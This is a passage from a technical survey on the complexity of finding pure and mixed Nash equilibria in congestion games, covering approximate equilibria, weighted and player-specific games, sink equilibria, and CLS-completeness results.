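Scheder and Tantow found a much shorter proof. They start from a weighted formula and turn its clauses into resources, as in the two-copy game. With ordinary weights, this does not work. Take a formula with these clauses:

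- "y is false", with weight 8
- "x is true", with weight 2
- "x is false", with weight 2
- "x or y is true", with weight 1

If both variables are false, the player for x has a cost of 3 from the second and fourth clauses. If she switches, her cost falls to 2, all from the clause "x is false". This improvement is smaller than a factor of 2, so with α = 2 she stays. The player for y also stays, because switching would raise her cost from 1 to 8. The state is therefore a 2-approximate equilibrium, although the assignment is not a local optimum of the formula.

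Spreading the weights further apart would increase the factor, but it could also change the formula's local optima. For instance, two clauses of weight 2 together outweigh one of weight 3, but if the weights became 9 and 27, the single clause would outweigh the two combined.

Scheder and Tantow avoid this problem with lexicographic weights, where clause j has weight 2ʲ. Each weight is greater than the sum of all the smaller ones, so the heaviest clause on which two assignments differ determines which assignment is better, as the first differing letter determines the order of two words in a dictionary. Any base larger than 2 gives the same comparisons. The proof uses 1 + α, so the delay for clause j is (1 + α)ʲ when no player satisfies it.

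With α = 2, the delays are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. Suppose a player's switch satisfies clause 3, whose delay is 27, and does not affect any heavier clause. Before the switch, her total delay is at least 27. After it, heavier clauses add nothing to her delay, because her switch would have satisfied any unsatisfied clause that contains her variable. Even if the switch breaks all three lighter clauses, her total delay is at most 1 + 3 + 9 = 13, which is less than half of 27. In general, the powers of 1 + α below (1 + α)ʲ add up to less than (1 + α)ʲ/α, so her total delay falls by more than a factor of α.

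Every improvement step in this game is therefore α-greedy. Players who ignore smaller gains have the same moves as players who accept any gain, and they take just as long.

### Giving every clause its own weight

The proof also requires that finding a local optimum remains PLS-complete when the weights are lexicographic. The two-copy construction described earlier does not show this, because it uses some weights twice. The clauses "if TOP is active, its first value bit is 1" and "if BOTTOM is active, its first value bit is 1" must weigh the same. Suppose the clause for TOP were heavier, BOTTOM were active with value 00, and TOP held a better solution with value 01. Both first bits are 0, so making TOP active would satisfy the lighter clause and break the heavier one. The flip variable would not change, and the search would stop too early.

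Scheder and Tantow therefore add a register that stores the value of the current solution, whichever copy is active. One group of clauses prevents each register bit from exceeding the matching value bit of the active copy, and a lighter group rewards register bits for being 1. When the inactive copy has a better solution, both a register bit and the flip variable have to change, but neither can change first. A further set of "shadow" variables, one for each value bit of each copy, breaks the deadlock:

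1. The shadow variable for the bit that would improve switches on. Heavy clauses allow this only if the inactive copy has the right input and all its gates are correct.
2. While the shadow variable is on, the limit on the register bit does not apply, so the register bit changes to 1.
3. A clause that contains the register bit and the shadow variable now requires the flip variable to make the better copy active.
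4. The shadow variable switches off again.

Each clause in this construction has at most four conditions. With at most two conditions per clause, the problem is easy under lexicographic weights, because an algorithm can find the best assignment by going through the clauses from heaviest to lightest and keeping each one that is compatible with those already kept. The problem is open for three conditions per clause.

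In the resulting game, every player has two strategies and no resource ever has more than four users. In Skopalik and Vöcking's game, the number of strategies for some players grows with the size of the circuit.

The delays can also be smooth functions. Scheder and Tantow add players with a single strategy so that every resource can have four users, and give the resource for clause j a delay of f(m·x + j), where x is the number of users and m the number of clauses. The proof works if f grows by at least a factor 1 + α whenever its argument increases by 1. The function (1 + α)ˣ has this property, and so does xᵈ over the range that matters, if d is at least 5m·ln(1 + α). For 100 clauses and α = 2, this bound is about 550. Caragiannis and colleagues had already proved hardness for high-degree polynomials, and for linear delays with negative constant terms, such as D·x − D.

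These games are not road networks, but in 2007 Skopalik and Vöcking conjectured that approximate equilibria are just as hard to find in networks. The grid of one-way roads does not prove this conjecture, because the large delays that keep players on their proper routes also make every gain small relative to a player's total cost. In the threshold game built from a triangle, player C chose between costs of 3 and 2.5, but in the grid the same choice is between 75 and 74.5.

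### Symmetric players and bounded jumps

In the hard games above, one additional user can multiply a resource's delay by a huge factor, or raise it from zero. Chien and Sinclair exclude this with a bounded-jump condition, under which one more user multiplies a delay by at most a fixed factor β. Even delays of βᵏ for k users satisfy it. Polynomials of degree d without negative coefficients satisfy it with β = 2ᵈ.

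Chien and Sinclair proved that if jumps are bounded and all players have the same list of strategies, play reaches an approximate equilibrium quickly. In their version, a player moves only if she saves more than a fraction ε of her cost, which corresponds to α = 1/(1 − ε). If several players can make such a move, the one with the largest relative saving goes first. Play then ends within about

n · β · ln(n·C) / ε

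steps from any starting state, where C is the highest cost that any player can have. With 100 players, β = 2, ε = 10% and costs of up to 10³⁰, this is about 147,000 steps.

The proof shows that the player who moves always has a fairly high cost. Suppose player i moves to a new strategy. Because the game is symmetric, any other player j could have moved to the same strategy, and j's cost there would have been at most β times i's new cost. But j's relative saving would have been no larger than i's, since i was chosen to move. So j's cost before the move was at most β times i's.

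The mover's cost is therefore at least 1/β of the highest cost in the game. The highest cost is at least the average, and the potential Φ is at most the total cost, so the mover's cost is at least Φ/(β·n). A move that saves a fraction ε of this cost lowers the potential by at least a fraction ε/(β·n), which can happen only for the stated number of steps.

The result does not depend much on the order of moves. It also holds if the player with the largest absolute saving or the highest cost goes first. If an adversary chooses the order but must give everyone a turn within every T steps, the bound becomes

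n · (β + 1) · ln(n·C) · T / (ε(1 − ε)).

Even if players have different thresholds, the number of times a tolerant player can move depends on her own threshold and hardly at all on the others'. But her last move may come very late. Chien and Sinclair construct a game in which one tolerant player has no reason to move until all the others, who respond to any gain, have finished an exponentially long sequence of moves.

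Finding an exact equilibrium remains PLS-complete in symmetric games with bounded jumps, even for β = 2. Chien and Sinclair prove this by changing the delays in the symmetric game of Fabrikant and colleagues. A clause resource of weight w now has delay w for one or two users and 2w for three, and each player's marker has delay M for one user and 2M for more. A player's two strategies contain the same clauses, so the added delays don't affect which one she prefers.

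The markers affect how much a player gains in relative terms. A player with a marker to herself pays M for it, which is more than twice the total weight of her clauses, so switching saves her less than a quarter of her cost. With ε = 25%, every state in which each player has her own marker is therefore an approximate equilibrium, whatever the formula. Chien and Sinclair warn that approximate equilibria of the changed game may have little to do with those of the original. Convergence is fast here partly because players have large costs they cannot avoid.

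*The complexity of approximate Nash equilibrium in congestion games with negative delays* (Magniez, de Rougemont and colleagues, 2011) studies games in which resources can have negative delays, which reward players for using them. If all delays are negative, players still reach an approximate equilibrium quickly in symmetric games with bounded jumps. If delays can be positive or negative, finding an approximate equilibrium becomes PLS-complete. A reward can cancel most of an unavoidable delay, which makes small savings large again relative to the player's total cost.

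Symmetry also matters. Skopalik and Vöcking constructed asymmetric games with bounded jumps and a number of resources proportional to n, in which every sequence of α-greedy steps from a certain state to an α-approximate equilibrium is exponentially long. In an asymmetric game, a high-cost player may be unable to copy the strategy that a low-cost player has just adopted. The potential can then consist mostly of costs that no player can reduce, while low-cost players keep making moves that barely change it.

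### Scheduling the moves

Even if an improvement path from one state is long, an algorithm can start from another state and choose the order of moves. Caragiannis and colleagues do this to find a (2 + ε)-approximate equilibrium in polynomial time for linear delays with nonnegative coefficients, in both symmetric and asymmetric games. For polynomial delays of fixed degree d, their approximation factor is d^(O(d)).

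The algorithm first computes each player's optimistic cost, the lowest cost she could have if nobody else were playing, and gives her the strategy that achieves it. It then divides the players into blocks by optimistic cost, from highest to lowest. The ratio of the highest optimistic cost in a block to the lowest can be large, but it is polynomial in n. With 100 players and linear delays, for example, it might be as high as 400 million.

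The players then move in phases. In phase 1, players in block 1 may make a best response if it lowers their cost by a factor of more than p, which is slightly above 2. For players in block 2, the factor must be more than q, which is slightly above 1. With 100 players, p might be about 2.1 and q 1.01. When nobody in the two blocks can make such a move, the players in block 1 never move again. In phase 2, the threshold is p for block 2 and q for block 3, and later phases continue in the same way.

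Players in block 1 never move again, so the algorithm works only if later moves hardly affect them. At the end of phase 1, no player in block 2 can lower her cost by more than about one per cent. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that with linear delays, the potential of such a state is at most slightly more than twice the lowest possible. (This is the potential of the game that these players play among themselves while everyone else stays put.)

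Now suppose that some of them make large moves in phase 2. Each mover's last move lowers the movers' potential by at least p − 1 times her new cost, and these new costs add up to at least the potential at the end of the phase. The potential would therefore fall to at most 1/p of its starting value, which is below its lowest possible value because p is greater than 2. So these moves are possible only if the movers' potential was already so small that the contribution of block 3, which this calculation leaves out, matters. In that case, their moves change the costs of block 1 very little.

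The bound on the number of moves does not depend on the number of resources or the size of the delays, but it is still large. With the thresholds above, the bound for the first phase is 16·n¹¹, or 1.6 × 10²³ moves for 100 players.

The factor of 2 comes from the ratio between the potential of a near-equilibrium and the lowest potential, which can be 2 for linear delays. Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi (2020), in *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games*, got around this limit by having players respond to modified delays while the algorithm runs, which leads them to states with a lower potential. The table lists the factors without the arbitrarily small ε that must be added to each.

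| Degree of the delays | Earlier factor | Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.35 |
| 3 | 20 | 8.60 |
| 4 | 111 | 27.46 |
| 5 | 571 | 98.14 |

The algorithm of Caragiannis and colleagues uses only best responses, so a short sequence of selfish moves leads from its starting state to an approximate equilibrium. Players without a schedule may not find this sequence. They would have to start from their optimistic strategies, wait for their block's turn, and forgo moves whose gains are below the current threshold. In the improved version, they would also have to respond to delays other than the ones they experience.

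### Low total cost without an equilibrium

Ignoring small gains does help undirected players reach a reasonably low total cost sooner, whether or not play has settled. Awerbuch, Azar and colleagues study this in *Fast Convergence to Nearly Optimal Solutions in Potential Games*. They judge what is reasonably low by the price of anarchy, the ratio of the worst equilibrium's total cost to the lowest total cost of any state, which is 2.5 for linear delays.

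They show that in games with polynomial delays, including asymmetric ones, players with a relative threshold reach a state whose total cost is close to this standard after polynomially many steps. Players may move in any order, as long as everyone regularly gets a turn. The total cost falls to about 2.5 times the minimum for linear delays, and to at most about dᵈ times the minimum for polynomial delays of degree d.

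The proof is simplest if the player with the largest absolute saving always moves next. If the amounts that players above their thresholds could each save by moving alone add up to more than a fraction δ of the total cost, one of these players can save at least δ/n of the total cost. The potential is at most the total cost, so her move lowers the potential by at least a fraction δ/n, which can happen only polynomially often. If the sum is smaller, the players as a whole have little left to gain. For linear delays, the total cost is at most 2.5 times the minimum, plus twice what all players could save, so in this case it is at most slightly more than 2.5 times the minimum.

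The state need not be an approximate equilibrium. Players with low costs may still be able to cut them by a large factor and may keep doing so for exponentially many steps, as in Skopalik and Vöcking's asymmetric games. The total cost can rise again during this time, but Awerbuch and colleagues show that it is above the standard in only polynomially many states and never rises by more than a factor proportional to d.

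The threshold is necessary for this result. Awerbuch and colleagues construct a game with linear delays in which players who accept any gain can make exponentially many best responses and still have a total cost at least on the order of √n/log n times the minimum. The game contains a binary counter, and each player in the counter also has a strategy that would have a much lower cost if nobody else used it. Whenever she gets a turn, about √n other players have just moved onto that strategy's resource, so she gains nothing by switching to it.

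### Avoiding only the worst strategy

A much weaker requirement is that no player uses a worst response, Ahunbay and colleagues' term for a strategy that is worse for her than all her others. This requirement depends only on how each player ranks her strategies, so unlike a relative threshold, it is not affected by adding an unavoidable delay to all of them.

Finding a state without worst responses is PLS-complete in potential games whose payoffs are given by circuits. This is expected when each player has two strategies, because avoiding the worse one means choosing the better one, so the state is an exact equilibrium. But the problem stays hard when players have many strategies and must avoid only the worst one. The proof needs special circuits, and Ahunbay and colleagues use a probabilistic argument to show that they exist, without constructing them explicitly.

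The difficulty comes from having to satisfy every player at once. Suppose only some players have to use a strategy from the top part of their ranking. If each player chooses at random, on average 60% of them will use one of their best 60% of strategies, so random choice quickly produces a state in which half of them do. Ahunbay and colleagues show that finding a state better than random choice provides, such as one where 60% of players use a strategy from their top half, is NP-hard. This hardness result is about games in general, which may have no equilibrium.

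### Polynomials of fixed degree

For linear delays with nonnegative coefficients, finding an exact equilibrium is PLS-complete, but finding a 1.61-approximate equilibrium is easy. Nobody knows at which factor between 1 and 1.61 the problem becomes easy, or whether it is hard for any factor above 1. There is a similar gap for polynomial delays of higher fixed degree. Scheder and Tantow list this as an open problem, since their reduction needs a degree that grows with the number of clauses.

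Players can evaluate a circuit even when the degree is fixed. In the gates that Christodoulou and his co-authors built for delays proportional to the load, a gate player's delay at her own gate is at least √3 ≈ 1.73 times as large with the wrong value as with the correct one. If the delays shrink steeply enough from gate to gate, each correction reduces her total delay by nearly this factor. Players who ignore savings below a factor of 1.7 would therefore still reach the correct output.

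Players with linear delays and this threshold can compute a circuit's output, but they cannot feed it back to run a local search unless every problem in PLS is solvable in polynomial time. If a polynomial-time reduction from FLIP worked for these players, the algorithm of Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi would find a local optimum of FLIP in polynomial time, and FLIP is PLS-complete.

No such argument rules out the search for factors closer to 1. Caragiannis and colleagues believed that no polynomial-time algorithm finds (1 + ε)-approximate equilibria for every ε, even with linear delays. Before the improvement to 1.61, they also thought their factor of 2 was close to the best possible.

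## Games without a potential: weighted players and play that never ends

Every game built so far has a potential, so play always ends, even if it takes 10³⁰ steps. Rosenthal's proof requires every user of a resource to add exactly one to its load, but on a real road, a lorry takes up more room than a car. When players add different amounts to the load, selfish play can cycle forever.

### Players of different weights

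In a weighted congestion game, each player has a positive weight, and the load on a resource is the total weight of the players using it rather than the number of users. All users of a resource still experience the same delay.

Rosenthal's potential is the total of the delays that players find on arrival if they enter one at a time, in any order. When players have weights, the order can change this total. Suppose a car of weight 1 and a lorry of weight 2 use a road whose delay is the square of its load. The total is 1 + 9 = 10 if the car arrives first and 4 + 9 = 13 if the lorry does.

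With linear delays, a game with weighted players still has a potential, which is the sum of each player's delay on arrival multiplied by her weight. If the delay equals the load, a car of weight 1 and a lorry of weight 2 give 1·1 + 2·3 = 7 when the car arrives first and 2·2 + 1·3 = 7 when the lorry does. Because the order does not matter, a move changes the sum by the mover's weight times the change in her cost. This is why the weighted road networks built from Node-Max-Cut have equilibria. On the quadratic road, the sum is 19 when the car arrives first and 17 when the lorry does, so it depends on the order and is not a potential.

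In *On the Existence of Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, Harks and Klimm (2012) determined which continuous delay functions guarantee an equilibrium in every weighted game. Either all delays must be linear, possibly with a constant term, or all must have the form a·e^(cx) + b, with the same c for every resource. In both cases, every improvement path also ends. For any other set of functions, some game with at most three players has no equilibrium. One such set is the fourth-power delay functions that the U.S. Bureau of Public Roads proposed and traffic engineers commonly use.

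### A cycle of four moves

An exercise by Kesselheim and Heuser (2024), in *Algorithmic Game Theory*, has a light player of weight 1, a heavy player of weight 2 and three resources. The light player uses either a alone or both b and c. The heavy player uses either b alone or both a and c. Finding suitable delays is left to the student, and these work:

| Resource | Load 1 | Load 2 | Load 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
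| a | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| b | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Play then goes like this:

| Light player uses | Heavy player uses | Light player's cost | Heavy player's cost | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | 10 | 12 | heavy to a and c, for 10 |
| a | a and c | 10 | 10 | light to b and c, for 5 |
| b and c | a and c | 5 | 15 | heavy to b, for 12 |
| b and c | b | 12 | 12 | light to a, for 10 |

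The last move leads back to the first row. A potential would have to fall four times and end up where it started, so the game has no potential. The table also contains all four states, so there is no equilibrium. Resource b has no delay when the light player is alone on it but a delay of 12 when the heavy player is. In an unweighted game, these two delays would be equal.

According to Milchtaich's *Network Topology and Equilibrium Existence in Weighted Network Congestion Games* (2015), Libman and Orda published the first such example on a road network in 2001. Milchtaich adds that every finite game, including matching pennies, is equivalent to some weighted game on a road network if certain roads may be closed to certain players. Without weights, this is true only of games with an exact potential.

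### How close to stable a weighted game must be

Play may still end if players ignore small gains. When delays are polynomials of degree d with nonnegative coefficients, a d-approximate equilibrium always exists, and players who move only when this cuts their delay by more than a factor of d eventually reach one. Caragiannis and Fanelli (2019) proved this in *On approximate pure Nash equilibria in weighted congestion games with polynomial latencies*.

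In the other direction, *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* constructs games with polynomial delays of degree at most d that have no α-approximate equilibrium for any α below a bound that grows at least like √d/(2 ln d). The simplest version has a heavy player, a light player and four resources. For example, the players can have weights 2 and 1, with delay 40x on a₀ and b₀ and 9x² on a₁ and b₁, where x is the load. The heavy player chooses either a₀ and a₁ or b₀ and b₁, while the light player chooses either a₀ and b₁ or b₀ and a₁.

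The players always share exactly one resource:

| Shared resource | Heavy player's cost | Light player's cost |
|---|---|---|
| a₀ or b₀ (linear) | 156 | 129 |
| a₁ or b₁ (quadratic) | 161 | 121 |

The heavy player prefers to share a linear resource, and the light player prefers to share a quadratic one. Either can change which kind they share by switching strategy, so one of them always wants to switch, as in matching pennies.

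The heavy player saves only about 3% each time, so players who ignored savings below 4% would stop. The best choice of weights and delays raises the factor to 1.054 for degree 2 and 1.153 for degree 4. Larger degrees need more light players, because a game with n players and nondecreasing delays always has an n-approximate equilibrium. When a player moves, the delay of each other player rises by at most the mover's new delay. If the mover's delay falls by more than a factor of n, she saves more than the others lose together, so the total delay falls. The total delay is therefore a potential for players who move only for gains this large.

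For degree 4, every game has a 4-approximate equilibrium, but some games have no α-approximate equilibrium for any α below 1.153. It is unknown whether every game has one for factors between 1.153 and 4, and this gap widens as the degree grows.

### A circuit with a switch

Since some weighted games have an equilibrium and others have none, one can ask how hard it is to tell them apart. Christodoulou and his co-authors answer this by attaching an unstable game to a circuit. They use the gates described earlier, whose delays are multiples of xᵈ, to evaluate a logical formula. The output player G₁ is on 1 exactly when the input satisfies the formula. They then make three changes:

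1. They shrink the weights and delays of the unstable game, so that its players hardly affect the circuit.
2. They add all the resources of the unstable game to G₁'s strategy for 1.
3. They give each player of the unstable game an exit, a new resource with a constant delay.

The two-player game above can serve as the unstable game for d = 2, with its players' weights changed to 0.002 and 0.001 and its delays changed to 0.00004x and 0.009x². These changes divide all the players' costs by a billion, so their preferences stay the same. The exit has a delay of 0.0001.

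If the output is 0, G₁ stays away from the small game. The small game's two players each have a cost below 0.0000002, so neither takes the exit, and they keep switching strategies forever. If the output is 1, G₁ uses all four of their resources with her weight of 1. Each small player's cost of staying is then at least 0.009, so both take the exit and play stops. Using these resources adds less than 0.02 to G₁'s cost, while the costs of her two strategies at her own gate differ by hundreds, so she still chooses the correct output.

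The whole game has an equilibrium exactly when some input satisfies the formula. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is therefore NP-hard, and because a proposed equilibrium is easy to check, the problem is NP-complete. Each satisfying input gives exactly one equilibrium, so counting the equilibria is as hard as counting the satisfying inputs.

Juliane Dunkel and Andreas Schulz had already proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether an exact equilibrium exists in games whose delays are step functions. The circuit method extends this to polynomial delays and approximate equilibria. It works with any unstable game, so a game with no α-approximate equilibrium for a larger α would give hardness for that α as well.

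### Why the inputs must lock

The proof needs a lockable circuit, which is one whose input players, whatever values they hold, have no reason to move once the gates are correct. Skopalik and Vöcking introduced such circuits for their game with a clock and a controller. Christodoulou and his co-authors lock the inputs by connecting each one to a single NOT gate, as described earlier.

Without the lock, an input player might leave a satisfying input to avoid a delay at the gate she feeds. The game could then lack an equilibrium even though the formula was satisfiable, and the reduction would give the wrong answer. The reduction would still be correct for unsatisfiable formulas, because every input leaves the small game running.

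The lock also keeps the players from searching for a satisfying input. If the gates settle on an input that does not satisfy the formula, the input players stay there and the small game runs forever, even if changing one bit would satisfy it. Play may therefore never reach an equilibrium even when one exists.

In games with a potential, the circuit's output had to change the circuit's input, and the resulting equilibrium could be many moves away and hard to find. Here the circuit runs once, and its output sets a switch that determines whether an equilibrium exists. The kind of hardness also differs, since the argument that PLS problems are probably not NP-hard relies on a solution always existing, which weighted games don't guarantee.

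If delays are polynomials of degree d, play is again guaranteed to end when players ignore moves that cut their delay by a factor of d or less. Finding a d-approximate equilibrium is in PLS, and polynomial-time algorithms exist for much larger approximation factors, of the form d^(O(d)).

### Drivers with different tastes

Play can also fail to end when all players have weight 1 but experience different delays on the same road. *Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria in Player-Specific Network Congestion Games* (Ackermann and Skopalik, 2008) gives the example of drivers who prefer freeways and drivers who prefer scenic roads. Rosenthal's potential cannot be used here because it sums one delay function per resource, and these players do not share one.

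Deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium is NP-complete even with two players. Ackermann and Skopalik prove this for one-way roads without using a circuit. They start from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether two travellers in a network can reach their destinations without sharing a road, and replace each road with a small subnetwork. A player alone in a subnetwork settles on her best route through it, but two players in the same one never settle. The game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when two separate routes exist.

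This method fails for two-way roads because a fast algorithm can find two separate routes on them. The proof for that case uses a Boolean formula. One player's route sets the variables, and the other player needs a route past every clause. If some clause is unsatisfied, both players end up in a subnetwork where they keep changing routes in response to each other.

A game without a potential can still have an equilibrium. Milchtaich showed in 1996 that if each player chooses one of several parallel roads and delays never fall as traffic grows, an equilibrium always exists, even though improvement steps can cycle. A potential does exist if players differ only in which roads they may use, as when trucks are banned from narrow streets. In that case, finding an equilibrium is PLS-complete even with three players, and the two-player case is open.

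### Sink equilibria

Sink equilibria describe where play can stay if it never ends. *Sink Equilibria and Convergence* (Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta, 2005) defines a sink equilibrium, on the transition graph of best responses, as a set of states that play cannot leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. A pure Nash equilibrium is a sink equilibrium with one state, and the four-move cycle above is one with four states.

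Every finite game has at least one sink equilibrium. If a randomly chosen player moves at each step, play eventually enters one with probability 1. In the game with the switch, each input to the circuit gives one sink. This sink is a single state if the input satisfies the circuit, and otherwise consists of the small game's four states.

Sinks also help describe play in models of gradual adjustment. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) proves that a cycle with no arrows leading out of it is stable under two standard models of this kind, best-response dynamics and the replicator dynamic.

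Fabrikant and Papadimitriou (2008) proved in *The complexity of game dynamics* that deciding whether a given state belongs to a sink is PSPACE-hard in graphical games, where each player's payoff depends only on her neighbours in a graph, and in games that model BGP, the protocol that networks on the internet use to choose routes. They left the question open for weighted congestion games.

Mirrokni and Skopalik (2009), in *On the Complexity of Nash Dynamics and Sink equilibria*, settled it by building a weighted game that runs a machine with limited memory. One player's strategy represents the machine's internal state, another's the position of its reading head, and each memory cell has a player who holds its symbol. A transition player carries out each step of the machine:

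1. She moves to the strategy that matches the current state, position and symbol.
2. She moves to a strategy that puts small delays on all the wrong next values, which drives the other players to the right ones.
3. She moves to a strategy that would be extremely costly if any of those players were still wrong.

Each of these moves lowers her cost. In an unweighted game, every round would have to permanently lower some part of the potential. Here a clock player, the only one with a different weight, raises the transition player's cost at the end of the round, and the next round begins. These players could make a light blink forever, because they don't rely on a counter that eventually runs out.

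To turn this into a hardness proof, Mirrokni and Skopalik modify the machine so that it halts if it rejects its input and otherwise erases its memory and starts again. If the machine accepts, play keeps returning to the starting state, so that state belongs to a sink. If it rejects, play stops in an equilibrium and never returns to the start. Deciding whether the starting state is in a sink is therefore equivalent to deciding whether the machine accepts, which is PSPACE-complete.

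It is also PSPACE-complete to decide whether a weighted game has any sink besides its pure equilibria, and thus whether random play could go on forever. Both results also hold for player-specific delays, since the clock player can have weight 1 if she has her own delay function. Even a rough estimate of the long-run probability of a given state is hard to compute, because it would have to distinguish zero from a positive probability.

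## Mixed strategies and learning rules

The hardness results so far for games with a potential concern players who each settle on a single strategy. Players might reach an equilibrium more easily if they randomise, or if they learn from past rounds instead of responding only to the current state.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's strategies. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, the players draw their strategies independently, and no player can lower her expected cost by changing her distribution. Every pure equilibrium is also a mixed one, so finding a mixed equilibrium is no harder than finding a pure one.

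A mixed equilibrium is sometimes much easier to find than a pure one. In the threshold game built from Local Max-Cut, the player at vertex v has delay Wᵥ/2 if she stays out, where Wᵥ is the total weight of the edges at v. If everyone else joins with probability 1/2, her expected delay from joining is also Wᵥ/2. Every player joining with probability 1/2 is therefore a mixed equilibrium for any graph and any weights, although finding a pure equilibrium of the same game is PLS-complete.

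### Where gradient descent stops

Suppose two drivers each choose between roads a and b, and the delay on a road equals the number of its users. One driver takes a with probability p, and the other takes it with probability q. Rosenthal's potential is 3 if they share a road and 2 if they don't, so its expected value is

F(p, q) = 3 − p − q + 2pq.

The first driver expects a delay of 1 + q on road a and 2 − q on road b. The difference, 2q − 1, equals the derivative of F with respect to p. The same equality holds in every congestion game, because a switch changes the player's cost and the potential by the same amount whichever strategies the other players draw, and so also on average.

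Gradient descent minimises a function by taking repeated small steps in the direction of steepest descent, without leaving the permitted range. On F, it stops where each slope is either zero or such that a further step would push a probability below 0 or above 1. These are also the conditions for a mixed equilibrium, since a driver who randomises must expect the same delay on both roads, and a driver who never uses a road must not gain by switching to it. Points that satisfy these conditions are called KKT (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) points.

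F has three such points. At (1, 0) and (0, 1), the drivers take different roads. At (1/2, 1/2), each driver tosses a coin to choose a road. At this last point, neither driver gains by changing her probability alone, but the point is not a local minimum, because raising p and lowering q by the same small amount lowers F.

### CLS and the first completeness proof

Constantinos Daskalakis and Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class CLS (Continuous Local Search) in 2011 for problems like this. An instance contains two continuous functions, written as arithmetic circuits. One assigns a value to every point of a cube, and the other maps each point to a next point. The task is to find a point where moving to the next point improves the value by at most ε. The input gives ε in binary, so ε can be exponentially small.

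John Fearnley and three co-authors later proved that CLS is the intersection of PLS and PPAD, a class of problems that involve finding a fixed point of a continuous function. Finding a mixed equilibrium of an arbitrary game is PPAD-complete. For congestion games, the problem is in both PLS and PPAD, so it is probably not complete for either.

Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, proved that it is complete for CLS. Their reduction starts from a function φ of two coordinates and looks for a point where gradient ascent on φ stops. One team of players chooses a point x and another team a point y, and all receive the payoff

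−(distance between x and y)² + ε·φ(x), with a tiny ε.

The first term leaves little randomness in the teams' choices. For example, if a coordinate of y is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, the x-team minimises the expected squared distance by choosing the mean, 0.5, and the y-team's best reply is then also 0.5. If φ rises in some direction from there, a small move in that direction gives a net gain, because the penalty grows only with the square of the distance.

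Each player chooses only one binary digit of a coordinate, which keeps the number of strategies small. A small step from 0111 to 1000 would then require four players to switch at once, so a "veto player" can override the last digits and make the step alone.

Gate players compute φ and its slopes. Their payoffs shrink toward the output, as in the circuits described earlier, so the result is again too weak to move the players who supply the input. Babichenko and Rubinstein reward the y-team for moving in the direction of the computed slope, and the x-team imitates the y-team. The points have more binary digits than the circuit reads, so the x-team can usually take a small step without disturbing the circuit.

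### Two ways to read an equilibrium

This construction needs payoffs that depend on five players at once, and its strategies are not routes through a network. In September 2026, Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan proved CLS-completeness for road networks with delays proportional to the load. They also proved it for coordination games, in which two players who interact receive the same payoff from their interaction. These games are hard even with two strategies per player.

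They start from the problem of finding a KKT point of a quadratic function p on a cube, which was already known to be CLS-complete. The potential of a pairwise game can't contain squares such as z², because it only multiplies the probabilities of different players. Replacing z by two copies, x and y, and writing xy for z² removes the squares, but it can add KKT points where x and y differ, which give no solution for p. For example, the only KKT point of p(z) = z² − z is 1/2. Its two-copy version is xy − (x + y)/2, which is the drivers' function F apart from a constant and a factor of 2. This function has KKT points at (1/2, 1/2), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and x and y differ at the last two.

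Pairwise games always have a pure equilibrium, so the game can't be designed to avoid these extra points. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan instead use the pure equilibria. They lay a fine grid over the cube and define a local search that moves one coordinate by one grid step whenever this lowers p. A local minimum of this search is so close to satisfying the KKT conditions that one can compute an exact KKT point from it. The search is in PLS, so Schäffer and Yannakakis's reduction turns it into a Local Max-Cut instance with one bit per vertex.

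For each of these bits, the game has a control value between 0 and 1 and its own two copies of z. One can read a solution off any equilibrium in one of two ways:

- If some control value is strictly between 0 and 1, its slope must be zero. The construction puts the same expression into the slopes of the control value and of its two copies, so this expression vanishes from all of them. The remaining terms force the copies to agree, and their common value is a KKT point of p.
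- If every control value is 0 or 1, the values describe a locally maximal cut. This cut gives a local minimum on the grid, and from there a KKT point of p.

An adapted grid of one-way roads then turns the coordination game into a road network.

Randomising therefore does not make equilibria easy to find in general, unless CLS is easy. Assuming that CLS is hard is stronger than assuming that PLS is hard, as the result for pure equilibria does, because CLS could be easy even if PLS is not. But Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan point out that Pavel Hubáček and Eylon Yogev have derived the hardness of CLS from cryptographic assumptions.

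### From hardness to learning

Babichenko and Rubinstein ask why these results should matter to anyone who does not want to compute an equilibrium. If specially designed algorithms cannot find one, "how can we expect decentralized, selfish agents to converge to one?" For pure equilibria, the argument has two premises:

1. Each player follows a rule that she can compute in polynomial time in every round.
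2. In every congestion game, players who follow these rules reach an exact pure equilibrium within polynomially many rounds.

One computer could then solve a PLS-complete problem in polynomial time by simulating all the players. So, as with the earlier procedures for choosing a starting state and an order of moves, no rules satisfy both premises unless every problem in PLS can be solved in polynomial time, at least by a randomised algorithm. The same argument works for mixed equilibria, with CLS in place of PLS.

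The argument applies well beyond improvement steps, even if players remember every round, follow different rules, exchange messages or act against their own interests. The first premise is hard to give up because a rule that no computer could carry out quickly is not a plausible description of how a driver or a router behaves. Most objections concern the second premise.

One objection to this argument is that it requires a rule to succeed in every game, while the games that players actually meet may all be easy. Under the cryptographic assumptions mentioned earlier, part of PLS is hard even on average, so one could generate random congestion games in which any such rule usually fails. But these games would come from a reduction, so they may not resemble games on real road networks.

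Players may also not need an exact equilibrium. If they ignore gains below a fixed amount, improvement steps end quickly, and gradient descent finds a mixed equilibrium with additive error ε in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε. The completeness results for mixed equilibria concern exponentially small errors. But if players judge gains relative to their own costs, accepting an approximate equilibrium does not remove the hardness, because finding an α-approximate pure equilibrium is PLS-complete in general.

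Whether players could take more rounds depends on how often they choose. Someone who drives to work 250 days a year for 40 years makes 10,000 trips, so even a large polynomial number of rounds is too many for commuters. Software that chooses a route a million times a second makes about 3 × 10¹³ choices a year, which is enough for an exponential process in a small game. The argument excludes only polynomial time, so a rule that needed n^(log₂ n) rounds, or about 2 × 10¹³ with 100 players, would be consistent with it.

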